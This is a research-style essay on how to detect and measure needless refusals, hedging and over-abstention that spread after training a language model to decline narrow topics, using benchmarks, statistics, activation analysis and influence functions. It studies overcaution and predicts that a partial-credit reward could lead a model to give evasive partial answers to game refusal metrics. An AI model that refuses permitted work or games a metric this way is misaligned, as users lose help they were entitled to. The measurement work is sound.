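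There is some reason to doubt that training a model to refuse also makes it hedge. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy its examples, so the spillover from training on stock refusals should mostly be more stock refusals. The unlearned model that began harmless answers with "No" was apparently repeating part of "No idea" and probably wasn't avoiding the subject. Hedging seems more likely to spread when the training replies themselves contain warnings, referrals and half-answers.

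Attempts to repair over-refusal could cause evasion more directly. The scoring rule in *FalseReject* counts a safe partial answer to any prompt as a success. Suppose a developer used this rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, with one point for each success. Let $h$ be the chance that a request is harmful. A full answer would earn $1-h$ on average and a refusal would earn $h$, while a safe partial answer would always earn 1. The model would do best by giving a partial answer whenever it had any doubt, and it would still score very well on refusal rate. This is a prediction, since *FalseReject* used the rule only for testing.

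### The case for deliberate caution

Some reticence is a deliberate policy. Askell and colleagues argue that a model talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's opinions more alike. They compare the model's restraint to professional reticence, which most people don't see as cowardice when, for example, a doctor doesn't tell patients how they vote.

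Caution can also protect people from physical harm. In the 2025 Model Spec, a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen. The compliant reply suggests that they "might consider leaving the area", recommends contacting the emergency services or the gas provider, and adds that the model isn't a trained professional. A confident list of steps, including unplugging the stove, is a violation. The model can't inspect the kitchen, and a wrong instruction could be fatal. The example also shows a drawback of hedging every instruction, since a model could safely tell the user to leave without hedging.

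Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec as stating that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". This is a good argument against avoiding a subject altogether, but a weaker one against Anthropic's default, under which the model can set out the arguments and withholds only its own opinion.

The argument from scale doesn't justify vagueness about facts, and Askell and colleagues still want the model to say that some claims are false. For example, the morality of abortion is contested, but whether abortion causes breast cancer is a factual question, and large studies have found that it doesn't. If a developer trained a model to withhold opinions about abortion without including factual questions, the model could fit the data by avoiding both. The narrowly trained JensUn++ model made the same kind of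 mistake when it refused every question about other facts related to the shuttle. Adding factual questions about abortion, with direct answers, to the training data would penalize the model for avoiding them.

Researchers who score evasiveness also have to decide whose policy to apply. If a user asks which side of the abortion debate is right, a reply that sets out the arguments and openly declines to choose follows Anthropic's default but might count as needless avoidance under OpenAI's rules.

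## How to detect spillover

A developer can look for spillover by giving the same prompts to the original model, the abstention-trained model and a neutral copy. The neutral copy needs the same amount of training with the same settings, on data that keep the original balance of answers and refusals. All three should run under the product's system prompt, since that prompt alone can greatly change how often a model refuses. *OR-Bench* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 55 percentage points more of the benchmark's harmless prompts when instructed to be helpful and safe.

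### Choosing the prompts

The prompts should range from the training domain to subjects far away from it. For a model that has learned to decline legal questions, the developer might use six sets:

| Test set | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompts | Can my landlord keep my deposit? | Declines |
| Harmless near neighbours | What does "plaintiff" mean? | Answers |
| Sensitive-sounding prompts on other subjects | How do I kill a Python process? | Answers |
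| Ordinary tasks | Write a recipe for lentil soup. | Answers |
| Answerable factual questions | Which river flows through Budapest? | Answers correctly |
| Contested questions | Should rich countries accept more refugees? | Follows the developer's policy on opinions |

The target prompts show whether the training worked at all. If the model still answers legal questions, a lack of refusals elsewhere means little.

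Researchers should choose the test sets before training, because afterwards they may be tempted to keep the prompts that happen to show an effect. Betley and colleagues, for example, found a much higher misalignment rate on their hand-picked questions than on questions registered in advance. The sets should also exclude every training prompt, including the contrast examples.

A prompt's distance from the training data can be measured with the model's own embeddings, the vectors that represent each prompt inside the model. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) does this with 47 training prompts and 2,999 test prompts at varied distances from them. Its prompts are attempts to trick a model into causing harm, so wider refusal is welcome there, but the same design with harmless prompts would show how far unwanted refusals spread. The hand-made sets are still useful because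 embeddings may not capture the kind of similarity that matters in training.

Some prompts labeled harmless are not, which can distort measurements of small spillover effects. For *OR-Bench*, a language model rewrote toxic prompts to make them safe, and three other models voted on whether it had succeeded. Two experts then checked the 1,319 prompts in the hard subset and flagged 38 (2.9%), though the researchers later judged only about nine to be debatable. If an abstention-trained model refused all 38 and the neutral copy answered them, those prompts would add 2.9 percentage points of apparent spillover.

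#### Benchmarks that still separate models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, kept the over-refusal measures from OR-Bench and XSTest but dropped WildGuard's because scores on it no longer distinguished models well. *OR-Bench* had already called XSTest too simple for the best models, since Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions.

An easy test can still detect spillover well. If the original model answers almost everything, new refusals stand out, and several of the fine-tuned models discussed earlier refused most of XSTest's safe questions. A very hard test can leave little room for the refusal rate to rise. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, while GPT-4o refused 6.7% and Llama-3.1-70B 3.0%. These rates are also higher than users would see, because the hard subset consists of prompts that at least three large models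 had refused. The full set of 80,000 prompts gives more realistic rates.

The harmless prompts need a matching set that the model should decline. Across the 32 models in *OR-Bench*, the rates of refusing safe and toxic prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, so a change in one usually comes with a change in the other. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 18 leading models on 141 biology prompts, combines the two rates in one score:

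$$J = \text{refusals of dual-use prompts} - \text{refusals of benign prompts}$$

Dual-use prompts ask for knowledge that could help or harm. If a model's refusal rate rises from 50% to 90% on these prompts and from 2% to 42% on benign ones, the model has become much more reluctant, but $J$, the difference between the two rates, stays at 0.48. Developers should report both rates as well as the score. $J$ also counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which a company serving biologists might dispute.

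Most of these benchmarks use single prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) also includes 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as a debate in an ethics course. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 96% of the safe single prompts, but with only a little over 60% of the scenario prompts. Many of the scenario prompts would be unsafe on their own, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. The result suggests that a model can pass a single-prompt test and still fail to take into account a user's earlier explanation of why a request is harmless.

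### Scoring the replies

No single scoring method catches every form of reticence:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Stock refusals | Refusals in unfamiliar words, deflections, hedging |
| OR-Bench's three labels | Direct and indirect refusals | Vague, incomplete or wrong answers |
| Abstention on questions the original answered correctly | Over-abstention | Wrong answers and hedging |
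| Hedging rubric | Needless doubt and missing content | Refusals, which contain no answer to rate |

Keyword searches take little compute and are often accurate enough for overall refusal rates. *OR-Bench* compared keyword searches with GPT-4's classifications on samples of replies, and the measured refusal rates differed by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2 for Llama-3-70B. But an error of that size could hide a spillover of two or three points, or make one appear where there is none. The researchers had also looked at each model's replies to 10,000 prompts to learn how it phrased refusals. Abstention training can change that phrasing, so a keyword list made for the original model may not fit the trained one.

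Safety classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting spillover because they label harmless text as safe, even when that text is a needless refusal to explain how to kill a Python process. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that one such classifier, LlamaGuard-3, usually detected less over-refusal in fine-tuned Gemma models than keyword matching did.

*OR-Bench* used GPT-4 to judge responses to its hard and toxic prompts. GPT-4 briefly explained its reasoning before classifying each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the researchers found that this step made it much more accurate. They counted both kinds of refusal together. Developers studying spillover should report them separately, since training might replace direct refusals with indirect ones, such as unhelpful suggestions, and leave the total unchanged.

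Partial refusals need their own label. Yuan and colleagues sorted replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. On moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a neighbour who is planning a mass shooting, DeepSeek-Coder never refused fully but refused partially 28.6% of the time. However, the partial refusal category covers several kinds of reply, including those that refuse and then answer, those that misunderstand the prompt, and admissions that the model doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, which seem reasonable.

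For factual questions, the developer first finds out what the original model knows. If $K$ is the set of questions it answers correctly, the over-abstention rate is

$$\frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ that the trained model declines}}{\text{questions in } K}$$

One correct answer may be a lucky guess, so it is safer to ask each question several times and keep only the questions the model nearly always gets right. The neutral copy should answer the same questions for comparison.

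The hedging rubric applies to replies the first judge labelled direct answers. A second judge records whether the reply reaches a conclusion, how much confidence it conveys, and how many points it covers from a checklist written in advance. For a factual question about tenancy deposits, the checklist might include the deadline for claims. The developer can compare confidence with accuracy, as in the hedging gap. If training turns many hedged answers into refusals, the remaining answers may look more confident, so the comparison should use only questions that all three models answered.

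People should check a random sample of the judge's labels from each model, without knowing which model wrote which reply. Suppose the judge detects a share $s$ of real refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of answers. If these rates are the same for both models, then

$$\text{measured spillover} = (s-f)\times\text{true spillover}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of $s = 0.9$ and a false-positive rate of $f = 0.01$ for both models, a true spillover of 3.4 points would be measured as about 3.0. Error rates that differ between the models are worse. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the abstention-trained model's answers and 1% of the neutral copy's, the measured spillover would be about two points even when the true spillover is zero.

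### How the answer format changes abstention

Giving a model an "Unknown" option can make it abstain on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on true-or-false logic problems. Adding the option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had an answer. The same change to four-option questions reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points.

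The wording of the abstention option hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model generated an explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

To find out whether the models knew the answers, Ling and colleagues repeated the abstained problems without the extra option. The models got 66.1% right, when guessing would give 50%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, so

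$$k = 2(0.661) - 1 \approx 0.32$$

By this estimate, the models could have answered, without guessing, about a third of the questions they abstained on. The other abstentions may have been reasonable. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, abstained on 69.4% of the problems in one dataset, and when it had to choose an answer, it got only 52.5% of those problems right, barely better than guessing. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer (85.1% of the time).

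Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, seems to be part of the cause. It increased these abstentions in the smaller Gemma 4 models but made little difference in the two largest. Asking the models why they had abstained didn't help, because their answers attributed it to the question at least 94.6% of the time.

A spillover test should use the same format for all three models, and ideally repeat part of it in a second format. An abstention rate from true-or-false questions with an "Unknown" option is a poor guide to how often a model will decline an open question. Repeating the declined questions with a forced choice also helps to distinguish over-abstention from lack of knowledge.

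### A worked calculation

Suppose a developer gives 500 harmless prompts to each model. The original refuses 6, the abstention-trained model 21 and the neutral copy 4. The net spillover is

$$\frac{21}{500} - \frac{4}{500} = 4.2\% - 0.8\% = 3.4 \text{ points}$$

The raw rise from the original model is 3.0 points. Neutral training accounts for 0.4 of those points, which is only two prompts and could easily be chance.

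For an approximate 95% interval, write $p_a$ and $p_n$ for the two refusal rates and $n$ for the number of prompts:

$$(p_a-p_n) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n}+\frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{n}}$$

This gives 3.4 ± 1.9 points, or 1.5 to 5.3. The interval excludes zero, so chance in prompt selection is an unlikely explanation.

#### Why a paired test is better

That formula treats the two sets of replies as if they came from different prompts. In fact both models answered the same 500, and some prompts are likely to trip up both of them. A paired test ignores prompts on which the models agree. Let $b$ be the number that only the abstention-trained model refuses and $c$ the number that only the neutral copy refuses. The interval becomes

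$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the abstention-trained model also refuses three of the four prompts that the neutral copy refuses, then $b = 18$ and $c = 1$. The interval narrows slightly, to between 1.7 and 5.1 points. McNemar's test, which Ling and colleagues used for their comparisons, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. For 18 against 1, that probability is about 0.00008.

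Pairing helps much more when refusals are common. Suppose the abstention-trained model refuses 117 prompts and the neutral copy 100, with 95 in common. The spillover is again 3.4 points. The unpaired interval runs from −1.7 to 8.5, which includes zero, while the paired interval runs from 1.4 to 5.4.

#### Allowing for different training runs

Both intervals account for random variation in the choice of prompts, but not in training. Another random seed could produce a noticeably different model, so the developer should train several pairs of models with different seeds and calculate the spillover for each pair. If five pairs gave 3.4, 1.8, 4.6, 2.2 and 5.0 points, the average would be 3.4 and the 95% interval across runs would be about 1.6 to 5.2. Testing more prompts on one pair wouldn't reduce the error due to the random seed.

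Using six test sets makes it more likely that at least one will show an effect by chance. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, for each set. Even if a model refuses none of 500 prompts, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 needless refusals in a million similar requests.

### Early signs in the probabilities

A model can move towards refusal without yet refusing anything. The developer can detect the change by adding up the probabilities of the words that usually open the model's refusals. If the total is $P$, its log-odds are

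$$m = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

An increase from 0.1% to 2% raises $m$ by 3.0, although a count of refusals would probably show no change. Measuring $m$ takes only one pass through the model per prompt, so it can be repeated throughout training. Asking the original model to play a cautious assistant gives an even earlier but rougher forecast of which traits might change.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used a similar measure on a DeepSeek reasoning model. They made it skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests and compared its raw scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the next word. It refused only three requests, one of them about types of tea, but they reported that the gap between the scores was 3.43 times as large as when the model reasoned normally. They took this as a shift towards refusal, but the ratio shows such a shift only if "Sorry"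 already scored higher than "Okay" during normal reasoning, which seems unlikely for harmless requests. Subtracting one gap from the other, instead of dividing, would avoid this problem.

A measure of refusal based on the probability of certain opening words depends on which words are chosen. "I" may open a refusal such as "I cannot", but it also opens many helpful replies. The measure will miss refusals that start with "Thank you for asking!" and answers that stop halfway. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

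### Reading the change in activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a mark on how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in activations at the middle layer:

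$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big)$$

They then converted $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it made more likely. They also added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation, which produced text resembling the training data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipe language when asked for a joke about a barista.

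To check this, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent that didn't know what the models had learned. The agent asked each model up to five questions and identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

After abstention training, words like "sorry" and "cannot" would be more worrying than words like "court", which would show only that the data were about law. "Sorry" and "cannot" would suggest that the model leans towards refusing on any subject. None of the 33 models had learned to refuse, so this use of the method is speculative.

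Minder and colleagues also tested the effect of the change by replacing the part of each activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. Three small models then got worse at predicting their training data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could run the same test on recipe requests. If the refusals disappeared, a constant shift in the activations would be a likely cause.

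The trace weakened substantially when the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples. When they mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training. Broad assistant training left little or no trace. The method is therefore better suited to models trained on a customer's small set of refusals than to those trained on a large company's mixed data, and finding no trace is weak evidence that a model has no spillover.

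### Searching for refused topics

Fixed test sets can find only the refusals that someone thought to test for. Rager and colleagues built an automatic search for refused topics. It starts the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue the list. Each new topic becomes the starting point for another list. The model then writes six requests about each topic and tries to answer them. The search records a topic as refused if at least half of the attempts fail.

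The researchers tested the search on Tülu 3, whose published safety data cover 36 topics. It found 30 of them according to the results table, though the abstract gives 31. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts. The search was much more useful on the DeepSeek model, where it revealed refusals on Chinese politics that direct questions had missed.

It also found ten groups of political topics that a supposedly uncensored version of the DeepSeek model refused when compressed to 8-bit numbers but not when uncompressed. Developers should therefore test the exact version they plan to release.

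Rager and colleagues note that the search doesn't distinguish intentional refusals from unintentional ones. Running it on the original model, the abstention-trained model and the neutral copy would help, because a topic that appears only for the abstention-trained model may be spillover. But the search starts from the topics a model lists as forbidden, and a model that has begun to refuse recipes may not list cooking. The method also requires the developer to write the start of the model's reply, which many commercial services don't allow.

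### Tracing abstention to training examples

Once a test has found spillover, the developer may want to know which examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how much a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a behaviour measured by $f$, the influence of example $z_i$ is

$$I(z_i) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of that example's loss, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the behaviour, and $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss around the current weights. To study needless refusals of recipe requests, $f$ could be the average log-probability of refusing them.

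Deleting the examples with the highest scores may not fix the spillover. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the training data of four models with up to 7 billion parameters by each example's influence on whether the model says "I don't know". They took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

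Rewriting the selected responses worked much better than deleting them. The models declined more unanswerable questions when the researchers replaced those responses with abstentions, and fewer when they replaced them with answers. The same changes to random examples had smaller effects. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though it didn't predict the effect of deleting them.

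The gains were largest on the two kinds of unanswerable question the researchers had targeted, but the results of a safety-refusal test were less reassuring. Rewriting influential examples as refusals cut OLMo2-7B's XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, while rewriting random ones left it at 0.504. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as over-refusal, but rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance also gave 0.252, so the score can't be measuring over-refusal alone. Deleting random examples raised the score to 0.600, and deleting either influential group changed it less.

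A developer using this method would first look for highly ranked prompts that deserve an answer and replace the refusals with answers. Where the model should decline, the response needs a different change, such as giving reasons instead of a stock refusal. The developer then has to retrain the model and repeat the spillover test, because the ranking alone doesn't show whether the changes will work.
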